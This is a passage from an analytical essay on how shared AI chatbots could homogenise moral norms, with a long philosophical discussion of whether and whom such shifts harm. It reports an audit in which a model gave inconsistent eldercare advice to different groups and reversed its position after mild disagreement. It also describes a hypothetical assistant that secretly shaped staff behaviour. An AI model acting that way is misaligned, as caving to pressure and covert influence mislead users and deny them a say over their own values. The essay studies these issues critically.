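These chances of error matter even if we already know that the new norm is better, because people who follow a source on one norm will probably follow it on others. Over 50 norms, a source that is 80% reliable would leave all ten communities right on about 40 and wrong on the same ten or so. Independent communities would each make about ten mistakes too, but for nearly every mistake, some other community would have the right answer.

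Using models from several companies would help only if the models made different mistakes. Suppose five communities copy one 80% reliable model and five copy another. If the correlation between the two models' errors is $r$, the chance that all ten communities are wrong is

$$0.2^2 + r \times 0.2 \times 0.8$$

If two sources are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong on the same question is 4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, the chance that both sources are wrong would be about 16%, not much better than the 20% for a single source. Greater accuracy may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly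 correlated errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that the remaining variety can be hard to use. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Researchers can check the answers to legal questions and forecasts, so these figures are only a rough guide to disputes about norms.

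*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 versions of language models with human choices in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models were closer to the average human choices, and varied less in how close they were. If models reliably reproduced average opinion, communities that copied them would also copy the mistakes in that opinion.

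### The lock-in hypothesis

A shared source could become harder to correct if it also learned from the people it had influenced. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that models trained on today's opinions would entrench today's moral mistakes. They trained 18 models on texts from 1221 to 2022, with a small and a large model for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. They set three tasks for methods of aligning AI with human values: follow values as they change, predict later values, and interact with the simulated people without holding back their progress.

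In one version of the third task, a method that extrapolated from past changes in values scored 38.96, against 36.65 for one that only kept up with current values. But the simpler method scored 38.65 with a different training technique. The researchers call their results exploratory. Their stand-ins reflected historical trends poorly, and nearly all the texts were in English. The scores also rise as a method gets closer to the values of later centuries, so they can't distinguish moral progress from mere change.

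The lock-in hypothesis offers a mechanism for this kind of entrenchment. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that people and AI pass the same beliefs back and forth, and that each treats the echo as new evidence. Their mathematical model has $N - 1$ people and one AI, all estimating some unknown quantity. Each person makes their own noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's. The AI gives a weight of $\lambda_1$ to each person's confidence, and each person gives a weight of $\lambda_2$ to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's confidence as equal to one's own. The group becomes certain of a false value if

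$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on each trip from people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.12, it is $100 \times 0.12 \times 0.12 = 1.44$, and ten trips multiply the original confidence by about 38. People's own measurements add new evidence only at a steady rate, so the recycled confidence, which carries any errors in the early measurements, soon outweighs it. If the factor is below 1, the recycled confidence shrinks with each trip and everyone's estimate approaches the truth.

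Lock-in looks almost inevitable in this model because the AI adds up the confidence of all its users, so weights of just over 0.1 are enough among 100 people. If it averaged their confidence instead, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI's confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger. They also list forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data.

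The researchers then simulated the process with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. It played 100 people with different opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for young people, and an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported them back. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. Since the same model played every part and the simulated people saw no new evidence, this shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is among real people.

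Finally, they looked for signs of lock-in across about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, though other measures gave mixed results for one of these dates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six analyses pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

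Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure is also limited to what people write about. A thousand messages about abortion could contain every possible opinion on it, so a narrower range of topics need not mean a narrower range of beliefs.

For a norm that really is better, the danger would come later, if conditions changed and the loop had made people too certain of the norm to give it up.

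### Two models of long-run effects

People often help strangers partly because others will hear about it, so cooperation depends on how people judge one another. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested how 21 language models make these judgments. Across 43,200 short scenes, someone helped or refused to help a person with a good or bad reputation, and the model had to call the potential helper "good" or "bad". The researchers then simulated 100 people who could give up some of their own payoff to benefit someone else. Everyone accepted the same model's judgments, and people tended to copy strategies with higher payoffs.

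Nearly all the models approved of helping people with good reputations and disapproved of refusing to help them, but they disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations. The table shows how much this can matter when the benefit of helping is five times the cost.

| Norm | Helping a person with a bad reputation is | Refusing to help that person is | Encounters in which people help |
|---|---|---|---|
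| Stern-judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

These figures are for the case where everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern-judging, produced the most cooperation in that case and almost none when people formed their own opinions without comparing them. If Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is bad, anyone who thinks well of Bob will think badly of Ann, so the disagreement about Bob spreads to Ann. Under image score, Ann's reputation doesn't depend on Bob's, so cooperation was moderate in both cases.

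This supports the argument that agreement helps people cooperate, but it also supports Mill, because the best norm depends on how information spreads. A society where everyone used stern-judging would have no working example of image score to turn to if people stopped sharing information about reputations. People also cannot assume that a model with a good goal will pick the right norm. When Pires and colleagues told a selection of models to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image score, which does worse than simple standing when reputations are public. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and real people would not all accept one model's judgments.

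*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes how AI that makes people cooperate could reduce the number of people who want to cooperate. In the paper's model, some people are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if the other person does, and the rest are selfish. Each person acts through either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can also cheat. People can't see each other's preferences, but they can see which AI the other person uses.

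In the paper's illustration, two people who cooperate earn 3 each and two who cheat earn 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator earns 5, and the victim earns 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, although this doesn't count as earnings. They make up 40% of the population, but without AI, cooperation is worth the risk for them only if they make up at least 50%, so everyone cheats and earns 1.

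The formulas then imply that 70% of conditional cooperators will adopt the moral AI. The other conditional cooperators cooperate with them, because they can see that these opponents will not cheat. Everyone earns more than before, but selfish people earn about 2.1 on average and conditional cooperators only about 1.3, because selfish people cheat those whose AI can't cheat back. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher earnings become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 40% towards about 17%, where nobody wants the moral AI. Cooperation then ends and everyone earns 1 again, but there are fewer conditional cooperators than at the start.

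Each person's preferences stay fixed in this model. The mix of people changes, as it might over generations or if people imitated those who did well. The result also depends on whether people can avoid being cheated. If they can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts the moral AI, earns 3, and neither type declines. Other outcomes still favour selfish people. The decline therefore comes from incomplete adoption and is not an argument against everyone sharing a norm of cooperation. But it shows that good conduct can spread while the motives that would sustain it without AI become rarer.

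### Verdicts, reasons and wording

People can agree in their verdicts, their reasons or only their wording, and the objection to agreement is stronger for some of these than for others.

The best-documented kind of convergence is in wording, and it is usually the least worrying. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) argues that shared AI writing help may make each writer easier to understand while reducing variety across writers. Less variety may be an aesthetic loss, but it becomes a moral one mainly if people lose words they need to describe a wrong.

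Similar wording can also look like similar thinking. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined this finding with 15 models and argues that the similarity thresholds can't distinguish a real shortage of ideas from the combined effect of a shared style and an identical prompt.

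The strength of the objection to agreement on a verdict depends on how likely the verdict is to be wrong and who could be harmed by trying an alternative. The objection has almost no force against the rejection of slavery, but more against a single norm of family care, because families differ and a village that tries another arrangement with everyone's consent risks little.

The objection is strongest when applied to agreement on reasons. People need to agree on many verdicts to cooperate, but they seldom need to share the same reasons. Suppose all the doctors in a hospital tell patients about mistakes. Some do it out of honesty, some because the patient may need further treatment, and some because they believe it prevents lawsuits. If a study shows that it doesn't prevent lawsuits, the norm will probably survive. If preventing lawsuits were the only reason any of the doctors had learned,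 the norm could collapse. Having several independent reasons also helps people see when a norm doesn't apply.

Models can converge on reasons even when their verdicts vary. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on moral cases in six languages. The verdicts often changed with the language, but the best-performing model reasoned mainly from consequences in every language except Hindi, where it appealed mainly to duties. A survey of verdicts alone would have missed this similarity.

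In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by five models with 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without a neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, while others discussed religious purification or cultural differences.

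The gap probably exaggerates how much models differ from ordinary people, because newspapers tend to invite contributors who disagree. The study also doesn't show how the models' essays affect readers' beliefs, but it gives some idea of how well a chatbot could replace Mill's opponents. When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their essays as varied as possible, the models supported the proposal under debate almost exactly as often as people did (49.6% against 49.7%). But each model typically found only about half of the people's distinct main arguments. Together, the five models found 98% of the arguments made by several people and 68% of those made by only one. Someone who asks chatbots for the other side of a question will therefore hear the common objections but may miss rarer ones.

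## Finding who, if anyone, is harmed

To show that a norm shift harmed anyone, an analyst has to find out who lost something and decide what to measure that loss against.

### The counterfactual account

On the counterfactual account of harm, an event harms a person if they would have been better off had it not occurred. *Bad Things* (Feit 2023) defends a version of this account, partly because it covers both events that cause pain, such as falling down the stairs, and events that deprive someone of something good, such as missing a promotion. The account also separates harm from wrongdoing, since a hurricane can harm people although nobody is to blame for it.

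An event can harm someone in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm, and still benefit them overall. For example, a surgeon harms a patient by cutting her, even when the operation saves her life.

In the invented country where the duty to care for parents is weakening, a widow named Rosa expected to move in with her son Daniel. He asked a chatbot called Alder whether he had to take her in, and it told him that adult children have no such duty. He found her a care home instead, where she is safe but lonely. If she would otherwise be living happily with Daniel, the advice harmed her.

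Suppose there is also a rival chatbot, Birch. If Alder hadn't existed, Daniel would have asked Birch and got the same answer, and Rosa would be in the same care home. On the counterfactual account, Alder's advice therefore didn't harm her. Birch didn't harm her either, because Daniel never used it. Yet she would be living with her son if neither chatbot existed.

This is a case of preemption, which every company in an industry could use as a defence. If five chatbots have the same slant, each developer can truthfully say that the norm would have changed even without its product. The defence is partly sound, since a regulator who banned only Alder would not help Rosa. But it is hard to believe that nothing harmed her when she lost her place in her son's home.

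### Replies to the preemption problem

In *Harm* (2015), Hanna mostly accepts the counterfactual verdict and tries to make it easier to believe. In his example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Hanna thinks the heart attack harms Batman in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future, but not overall, unless it hurts more than the cannonball would have. By the same reasoning, Alder's advice harmed Rosa in one respect but not overall.

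Hanna makes an exception when the same person would freely have done something worse, as when a man chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered. Hanna then compares the choking with what would have happened if the man hadn't acted on his "fundamental" intention to hurt his victim. Under this rule, a developer also can't excuse its model by pointing to a worse one it nearly released, if it had the same intention in both cases.

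Immerman gives a counterexample in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Suppose that if the man hadn't wanted to hurt his victim, he would have tried to improve the victim's character by hitting him with a baseball bat, which would have been even worse than the choking. Hanna's rule then implies that the choking did no overall harm. The rule is also hard to apply when a slant is an accident of training. The developer's fundamental intention was presumably to sell a useful assistant, so the rule would compare Alder with no product at all rather than with an Alder that gives more balanced advice.

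Feit keeps the counterfactual account but applies it to groups of events as well as single ones. He imagines that Bob breaks Feit's kneecap, and that Peter would have injured him in the same way at the same time if Bob hadn't. The two men harm Feit together, though neither does so alone. Alder and Birch would likewise have harmed Rosa together. This strategy develops a suggestion in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It needs a rule for leaving out irrelevant events, because Rosa would also have been better off without the group made up of the two chatbots and a singing blackbird. The obvious rule is to count only the smallest groups whose absence would have left her better off.

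In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) argue that accounts of this kind group events in the wrong way. Suppose X shoots Z dead, and Y then fires into the body. Y would have killed Z if X had not. On these accounts, the two shots count as a harmful group, although Y's shot did nothing to Z. Birch is in much the same position as Y, since it never advised Daniel.

The smallest-group rule also struggles with what looks like a clear case of joint harm. Two people inject the same victim with different substances that are harmless alone but deadly together. Each injection harms the victim, because he would have lived without it. The pair is therefore not a smallest group, so the rule implies that the injections don't jointly harm him.

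Norms could produce a similar case. One chatbot might persuade parents that their children will look after them, so the parents save nothing, while another persuades the children that they owe their parents no care. Either message alone might do little damage, because the parents would still have savings or family care, but both together would leave them with neither.

Feit's 2015 account gets the injections case right by also counting combinations of harmful groups as harmful. But Carlson and colleagues reply with the case of a man who takes two pills for a terrible headache. One pill would have cured it, and taking both gives him heartburn. He would have been better off skipping either one, so each pill is harmful, and on Feit's account the pair must be harmful too. Yet the pair also benefits him, because if he had taken neither pill he would still have the headache. The account therefore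 implies that the pair is both harmful and beneficial to him overall, which is impossible.

In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg drop the counterfactual test and argue that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely. They point out that a stock market crash can damage the economy even if another event would otherwise have damaged it just as much. On this view, Alder's advice harmed Rosa and Birch did not.

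Johansson and Risberg's analysis also avoids finding harm where there is none. Suppose Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs, and would otherwise have given him an even better one. The counterfactual account implies that the gift harmed Robin. But they don't analyse what "adversely affect" means, and they accept that their account is in some sense less informative than its rivals. This matters little when everyone can see what affected whom, but it matters more for norm shifts, where people often disagree about that.

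Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, makes the answer depend on an explicit contrast. Getting Alder's advice rather than Birch's made no difference to Rosa, but getting it rather than a balanced answer made her worse off. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the advice harmed her. This fits the earlier table of baselines well. Johansson and Risberg object that it makes harm hard to use in moral rules, because a developer must either release a model or not, and can't release it relative to only one contrast.

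The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that moral theory should avoid the concept of harm. He argued that all existing accounts of it have serious problems, and that people more readily call an act harmful if they already think it wrong. Johansson and Risberg reply that one concept can cover very different events. There are many ways to murder someone, and "murder" is useful because it captures what they have in common. If disapproval distorts some judgments about harm, we can discount those judgments and keep the concept.

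Without settling this dispute, an analyst could report that Rosa is lonelier than she would be without chatbots, that Alder's advice led to the move, and that Birch would have given the same advice. People who disagree about the word "harm" could accept all three claims. If a law or company policy uses the word, the choice of account should depend on what is being decided. Joint harm is better for judging whether a rule for all chatbots would have helped Rosa, while Johansson and Risberg's analysis is better for identifying which chatbot affected her.

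### When failing to help counts as harm

The counterfactual account also seems to count failures to help as harms. In another of Bradley's cases, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman hadn't kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which Bradley finds implausible.

Hanna replies that the account has this result only if Robin would otherwise have received the clubs. If Batman merely considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the most likely alternative may be that he forgets the idea or never has it. If Batman really was going to give Robin the clubs, Hanna accepts that his change of mind harms Robin a little, since it deprives him of the clubs, which is also how the Joker harms him.

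Suppose Birch's developer builds a feature that tells carers about a state allowance, then drops it the day before launch. By Hanna's reasoning, this harms the carers who would have claimed the money. A competitor that never thought of the feature harms nobody, although its users are equally poor. It would be odd to blame the first company more for having had a good idea. Hanna can answer that his account only identifies harms and doesn't settle how strong a reason there is to avoid them.

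### How averages hide victims

A norm shift can make people better off on average and still harm many of them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account into a formula that counts losses separately from gains. They compare how well each person fares with how well the same person would have fared under a default action:

$$\text{expected harm} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\ U_{default} - U_{actual}\}\right]$$

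Here $U$ measures how well the person fares. Anyone who gains adds zero to the expected harm, so their gain can't cancel someone else's loss. Reversing the subtraction gives the expected benefit, and the average change in $U$ is always the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

Suppose one new norm gives 70 out of 100 people 2 extra units of well-being each and takes 1 unit from each of the other 30. Another gives all 100 people 1.1 extra units each.

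| Norm | Average change | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 people gain 2, 30 people lose 1 | +1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| All 100 people gain 1.1 | +1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Richens and colleagues illustrate the same point with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the first harms nobody, while 10% of all patients given the second die from it and would have lived without it.

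Richens and colleagues also suggest subtracting $\lambda$ times the expected harm from the average, where $\lambda$ measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. For the norm with 30 losers, the result is $1.1 - 0.3\lambda$. It stays positive until $\lambda$ reaches about 3.7, where a unit of harm counts about 4.7 times as much as a unit of benefit. The formula doesn't specify what $\lambda$ should be or which default to use. They suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent medical decision. The choice of default also determines whether failing to mention an allowance counts as harm.

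Expected harm is hard to measure because nobody lives both with and without the new norm. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), which argues against this kind of definition, notes that data can reveal such harm only for a population, and often only as a range. Suppose a field experiment finds that 60% of staff feel respected in offices with a writing assistant and 50% do in offices without one. The assistant may have helped 10% of staff and harmed nobody, or helped 50% and harmed 40%. Even if the experiment was perfect, its results are consistent with both.

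Following the same people over time and asking what changed for them can help narrow the range. Comparing smaller groups, such as junior staff or people writing in a second language, can also help, although each group's average may still hide people who are worse off.

### Effects too small to notice

A single chatbot reply rarely changes a norm noticeably, but that doesn't show that replies are harmless, as Parfit's "harmless torturers" illustrate. At first, each of a thousand torturers inflicts severe pain on one victim by turning the switch on a machine a thousand times. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

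Parfit thought the torturers act wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effect is imperceptible. *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez, 2014) applies the case to harassment and racism, where one remark may be a small part of what someone has to endure.

Each of Parfit's torturers can say that he adds too little pain for a victim to notice. The developer of a popular chatbot has a weaker excuse because it is responsible for all of its model's replies, like one torturer who turns the switch a thousand times. It is harder to say whether individual users are responsible, because each person who sends an AI-drafted message contributes very little to a change in what people expect, and no single user could prevent it.

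Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment, which considers the chance that an act does serious damage, deals with such effects better than Parfit's framework. Suppose each reply about family care has a one-in-a-million chance of leading someone to abandon a parent who needs help. A hundred million replies would lead to about 100 such cases. Nearly all the replies would do no harm and a few would do serious harm, so there would be no need to assume that anyone suffers an imperceptible harm.

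Small effects on a norm may cancel out if they point in different directions, or may do most of their damage at a tipping point, so we can't calculate the total harm by measuring the harm from one reply and multiplying by the number of replies.

### People who lose and people who object

The clearest victims of a new norm are people like Rosa, who planned around the old one and now lack something they need. But not everyone who loses something has a good complaint. A husband whose wife stops obeying him may be worse off, and on the counterfactual account the new norm has harmed him, but he had no right to her obedience. An analyst should list everyone who lost something, then ask whether each was entitled to what they lost.

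People who still follow the old norm may also lose. For example, an employer may stop granting leave to a daughter who cares for her mother at home, because it assumes that families use care homes. Her loss is different from that of a neighbour who is only upset that other families use them.

The neighbour's distress is real, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that if the law punished people for causing this kind of distress, they would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to. His argument is about legal punishment, so it doesn't show that the distress counts for nothing. But anyone who adds it to the total harm must accept that the abolition of slavery was a little worse because it offended slave owners.

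A change in wording that doesn't affect most people can still harm speakers of minority dialects. Suppose AI-drafted job applications become so common that employers begin to read regional grammar as carelessness. An applicant who writes the way her family speaks now gets fewer interviews. If she lets an assistant rewrite her letter and gets the job, the assistant has helped her, but she would have been even better off if employers' expectations hadn't changed. A survey that measured only whether she found the assistant useful would miss that loss.

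Each speaker who stops writing in the dialect makes it slightly less useful to the rest, so the decline can resemble the case of the torturers even if everyone acts sensibly. Preemption may also apply, because schools and broadcasters were promoting standard forms long before chatbots existed. But an AI developer can use that defence only if the dialect would have declined as far and as fast without its product. If AI brought the decline forward by 20 years, a generation of speakers lost something they would otherwise have kept.

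### Future people

People who grow up under a new norm may not miss the old one. One possible reason is that their preferences are adaptive, meaning they have come to want less because they can't get more. Jon Elster discusses such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Suppose the custom of visiting elderly relatives disappears, and fifty years later old people say they don't mind being alone. They may have lost nothing if well-being consists in getting what one wants, but if it also includes close relationships, as Nussbaum's list of capabilities suggests, they may be much worse off without knowing it.

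Contentment in difficult circumstances is not always adaptive in this troubling sense, since someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming for good reasons. An analyst's dislike of what people want doesn't show that their contentment is adaptive in this way either. If it did, the analyst could dismiss anyone's satisfaction with a norm. Better evidence would come from offering some of the old people regular visits and seeing whether they wanted to keep them after a few months. That test is still imperfect, because people can get used to visits as well as to being alone.

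A further difficulty is that the people who suffer under a new norm might never have existed without it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Parfit asks how many of us could truthfully claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

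Suppose chatbots weaken the norms that lead people to form lasting relationships. Couples meet, separate and have children at different times, and many of those children have less stable homes than children would otherwise have had. One of them, Mina, has parents who would never have met without the chatbots. If her life is worth living, the change in norms didn't make her worse off than she would have been, so on the counterfactual account it didn't harm her.

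The problem applies only when the event in question affects who comes into existence:

- It doesn't apply to anyone conceived before the chatbots had any effect. If the new norm leaves a ten-year-old with less support, she is worse off than she would have been.
- It applies quickly to norms about dating, marriage and having children. Other norms affect when people conceive more slowly, but over several generations even a small change in daily routines could alter who is born.
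- It applies to each decision separately. Mina owes her existence to the first chatbots, but not to a policy that a developer adopts when she is twelve. That policy can harm her in the ordinary way.

The last point is important because AI companies keep changing their models. A developer can't use the non-identity problem to excuse how its current model affects people who are already alive.

Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. An outcome can then be worse without being worse for anyone in it. Some philosophers reject that because they think anything bad must be bad for somebody. The proposal also doesn't apply when the number of people differs between outcomes, as it probably would if norms about having children changed.

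Others try to show that Mina is a victim after all. Johansson and Risberg discuss a related case in which a woman creates a child who has a good life but dies of a disease at about ten. Some philosophers think she harmed the child and others don't, and Johansson and Risberg suggest that suspending judgment may be reasonable. An analyst can still report that children in Mina's generation have less stable homes than the children who would otherwise have been born. That is a reason to choose a different policy, whether or not Mina has a complaint.

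### The community itself

People who dislike a norm shift often say it damages the community as well as its members. The English judge Patrick Devlin gave the best-known argument for this in a 1959 lecture, later published in *The Enforcement of Morals*. Two years earlier, a government committee had recommended legalising private homosexual acts between consenting men. Devlin replied that a society consists partly of shared ideas about how to live and falls apart without them, so it may protect its morality by law, just as it protects itself against treason.

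Hart agreed that no society can survive without some shared rules, such as those against violence and dishonesty. But he saw no evidence that people who depart from conventional sexual morality threaten society in other ways. He also thought Devlin tended to equate a society with whatever morality it has at a given moment. In that case, any moral change would destroy the society and replace it with another, so Devlin's argument would be true by definition and give no reason for alarm.

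Devlin replied that he hadn't claimed every departure from shared morality threatens society, only that such departures can, as subversive acts can. This claim is more sensible, but it needs evidence in each case. Parliament legalised private homosexual acts between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, and society did not collapse.

A Devlin-style argument about an AI-driven shift would have to predict something we can observe. If chatbots weakened the norm of keeping promises, people might trust strangers less or insist on more written contracts. But the victims would then be people who can no longer rely on one another, and we wouldn't need to count the community as a further victim. Feit reaches a similar view by arguing that only things with a level of well-being can suffer harm, so talk of harm to the planet or a business is loose or metaphorical. The same would presumably apply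 to talk of harm to a community.

Writing about immigration in 2007, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that cultures are always changing, and that a living culture survives by changing as its members respond to new circumstances. Trying to preserve a culture exactly as it is would mean preventing its members from doing what keeps it alive. On this view, the fact that AI has changed a community's norms doesn't show that it has damaged the community.

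Scheffler's argument is less reassuring if a culture's members are no longer the ones responding. Immigrants join a society, live with the results of the changes they bring and can argue with their neighbours about them. A developer in another country may change the same norms without doing any of those things. Cultures always change, but that doesn't make every source of change equally acceptable, any more than people's habit of changing their minds makes every method of persuasion acceptable.

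### Evils and wrongs without harm

Suppose a village has an old custom of singing to the dying. Families gradually choose quiet instead because of AI advice. Everyone is content with the change, and nobody is lonelier or less comforted. Some people would still think the world had lost something.

Joel Feinberg, in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), called evils that give no one a grievance "free-floating". He considered the loss of a traditional way of life as a possible example. We can therefore regret a change without inventing a victim. This also fits Parfit's view that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody.

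Feinberg doubted that free-floating evils could normally justify criminal punishment, since nobody can complain of being wronged. More basically, we have no agreed way to recognise them. People can call any change they dislike a free-floating evil, and their regret may simply be attachment to what they know. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test helps a little. If we would regret losing the singing but wouldn't want a village without it to take it up, we have to explain why it is valuable only where it already exists. A good explanation might be that the villagers' ancestors made the songs, so another village couldn't get the same thing by copying them. Even then, we must weigh the value of the songs against the families' own wishes about how their relatives die.

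An influence can also wrong people without making them worse off. Unlike a free-floating evil, such a wrong gives particular people a complaint. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines someone who slips into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, but the intruder had no right to be there. The company whose writing assistant quietly made its staff more patient may have done something similar. The staff are happier, but nobody asked them whether they wanted an assistant to change how they treat each other.

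One objection is that people influence norms all the time without anyone's permission. Novelists and advertisers do it, and so did the campaigners who turned public opinion against slavery. If influence required permission, moral reform would be almost impossible. The best reply is that the campaigners argued openly and their opponents could answer them. The company's influence seems wrong because it was secret and staff had no opportunity to object.

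A developer could also reply that it has no neutral option, because even refusing to answer affects what people think. That is a good defence of influencing people, but not of concealing the influence. Concealing it would still wrong users who would have agreed if asked, just as a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs a patient who would have said yes.

Others doubt that this is a wrong without harm. If controlling one's own values is part of living well, the secret influence did the company's staff a pro tanto harm, making them worse off in that respect even if they gained overall. Either way, the remedy is much the same. The company could have told its staff what the assistant was adding and let them turn it off. If they had all left it on, their norm might have changed just as much, but they would have had far less to complain about.

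## Reaching a verdict on one case when the evidence is incomplete

In Chinese tradition, adult children have a duty of filial piety, which includes respecting, supporting and caring for their parents. People who are unsure how much they owe can now ask a chatbot. *LLMs Create Fragmented and Contradictory Moral Orders in Eldercare*, an abstract for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, describes an experiment on the advice they might get. The researchers invented users who differed in gender, age, education, siblings and rural or urban origin. They put identical eldercare dilemmas to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each conversation had three rounds, in which the model gave a judgment and the invented user disagreed more forcefully each time.

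In the preliminary findings, the model held different groups to different standards, prioritized economic considerations and was especially lenient towards some groups. It also reversed its position after mild disagreement from some users but held firm with others.

The experiment measured advice that no real person received, so it can't show that anyone's view of the duty changed, let alone that a shared norm did. It also tested only one model, and people in China are more likely to ask a Chinese one.

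Other audits give a rough idea of what different models might do. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models moral dilemmas with and without extra context, such as emotional details or facts about a relationship. The context made nearly all the models more willing to approve of breaking a rule. A model might therefore be more willing to approve of a daughter ending her care for a parent if she describes her exhaustion than if she asks about the duty in general. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models, which could weaken the duty if those values include owing less to one's parents. But these audits also studied models, not the people who consult them.

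Anyone who wants a verdict now has to fill the gaps with assumptions. For the invented country, we can assume that 70% of people believed in the duty before chatbots, 55% do now, and 60% would now without AI.

### The care duty, question by question

Chance is easy to rule out here. Over ten rounds of random copying, a share that starts at 70% typically moves by about 14 points if the effective population is 100, but by only 1.4 points if it is 10,000. A 15-point fall would therefore be surprising unless nearly everyone took their view from a few sources. If they did, and chatbots weren't among those sources, AI would not be responsible for the fall, although some parents might still be going without care.

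Deciding which norm to measure is harder. In *The transition of eldercare responsibility and traditional filial piety concepts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues analysed Chinese attitudes from 2006 to 2017. Younger generations were more likely to hold adult children primarily responsible for eldercare, but they also scored lower on filial piety. An analyst could report that the old norm was getting stronger or weaker depending on which measure they used, so they have to choose the measure before seeing the results.

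The next gap is how much of the change AI caused. Other causes were already affecting family norms in China. Yan (2023), in *Familial affections vis-à-vis filial piety*, describes how family life has come to centre on children and grandchildren instead of ancestors, and argues that this is altering the ethical basis of eldercare. The estimate that support would be 60% without AI would have to allow for such trends, and it could easily be wrong. If the plausible range ran from 52% to 68%, AI might have raised support for the duty by 3 points or lowered it by 13. Any verdict on AI would then be premature, because even the direction of its effect would be unknown.

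The average could also hide a change in who does the caring. Suppose that without AI, 60% of sons and 60% of daughters would accept the duty, and that chatbots agree more readily with sons who want to refuse it. The shares might become 45% for sons and 65% for daughters. The average would fall by only 5 points, but daughters would be left with much more of the work. This pattern is invented, but it would add to an existing trend in China, where Shan and Chua (2024) report that daughters now play at least as large a part as sons in caring for their parents.

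The choice of baseline matters because the present 55% is below the 60% expected without AI but above the 50% expected after informed discussion. Someone who uses the first baseline to measure AI's effect and the second as a moral target would conclude that AI has moved the norm in the right direction. The 50% figure supports that conclusion only if discussion would lead people to a better view and not just a different one.

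Whether it is better to weaken the duty to care for one's parents depends heavily on what replaces it. Tan (2026), in *How Can China Solve Its Elder-Care Problem?*, describes the financial and emotional burden on adult children who are their parents' only caregivers, and the continuing stigma of retirement homes. Shan and Chua add that formal care is scarce. Dropping the duty would be proper demoralization only if parents no longer needed its protection.

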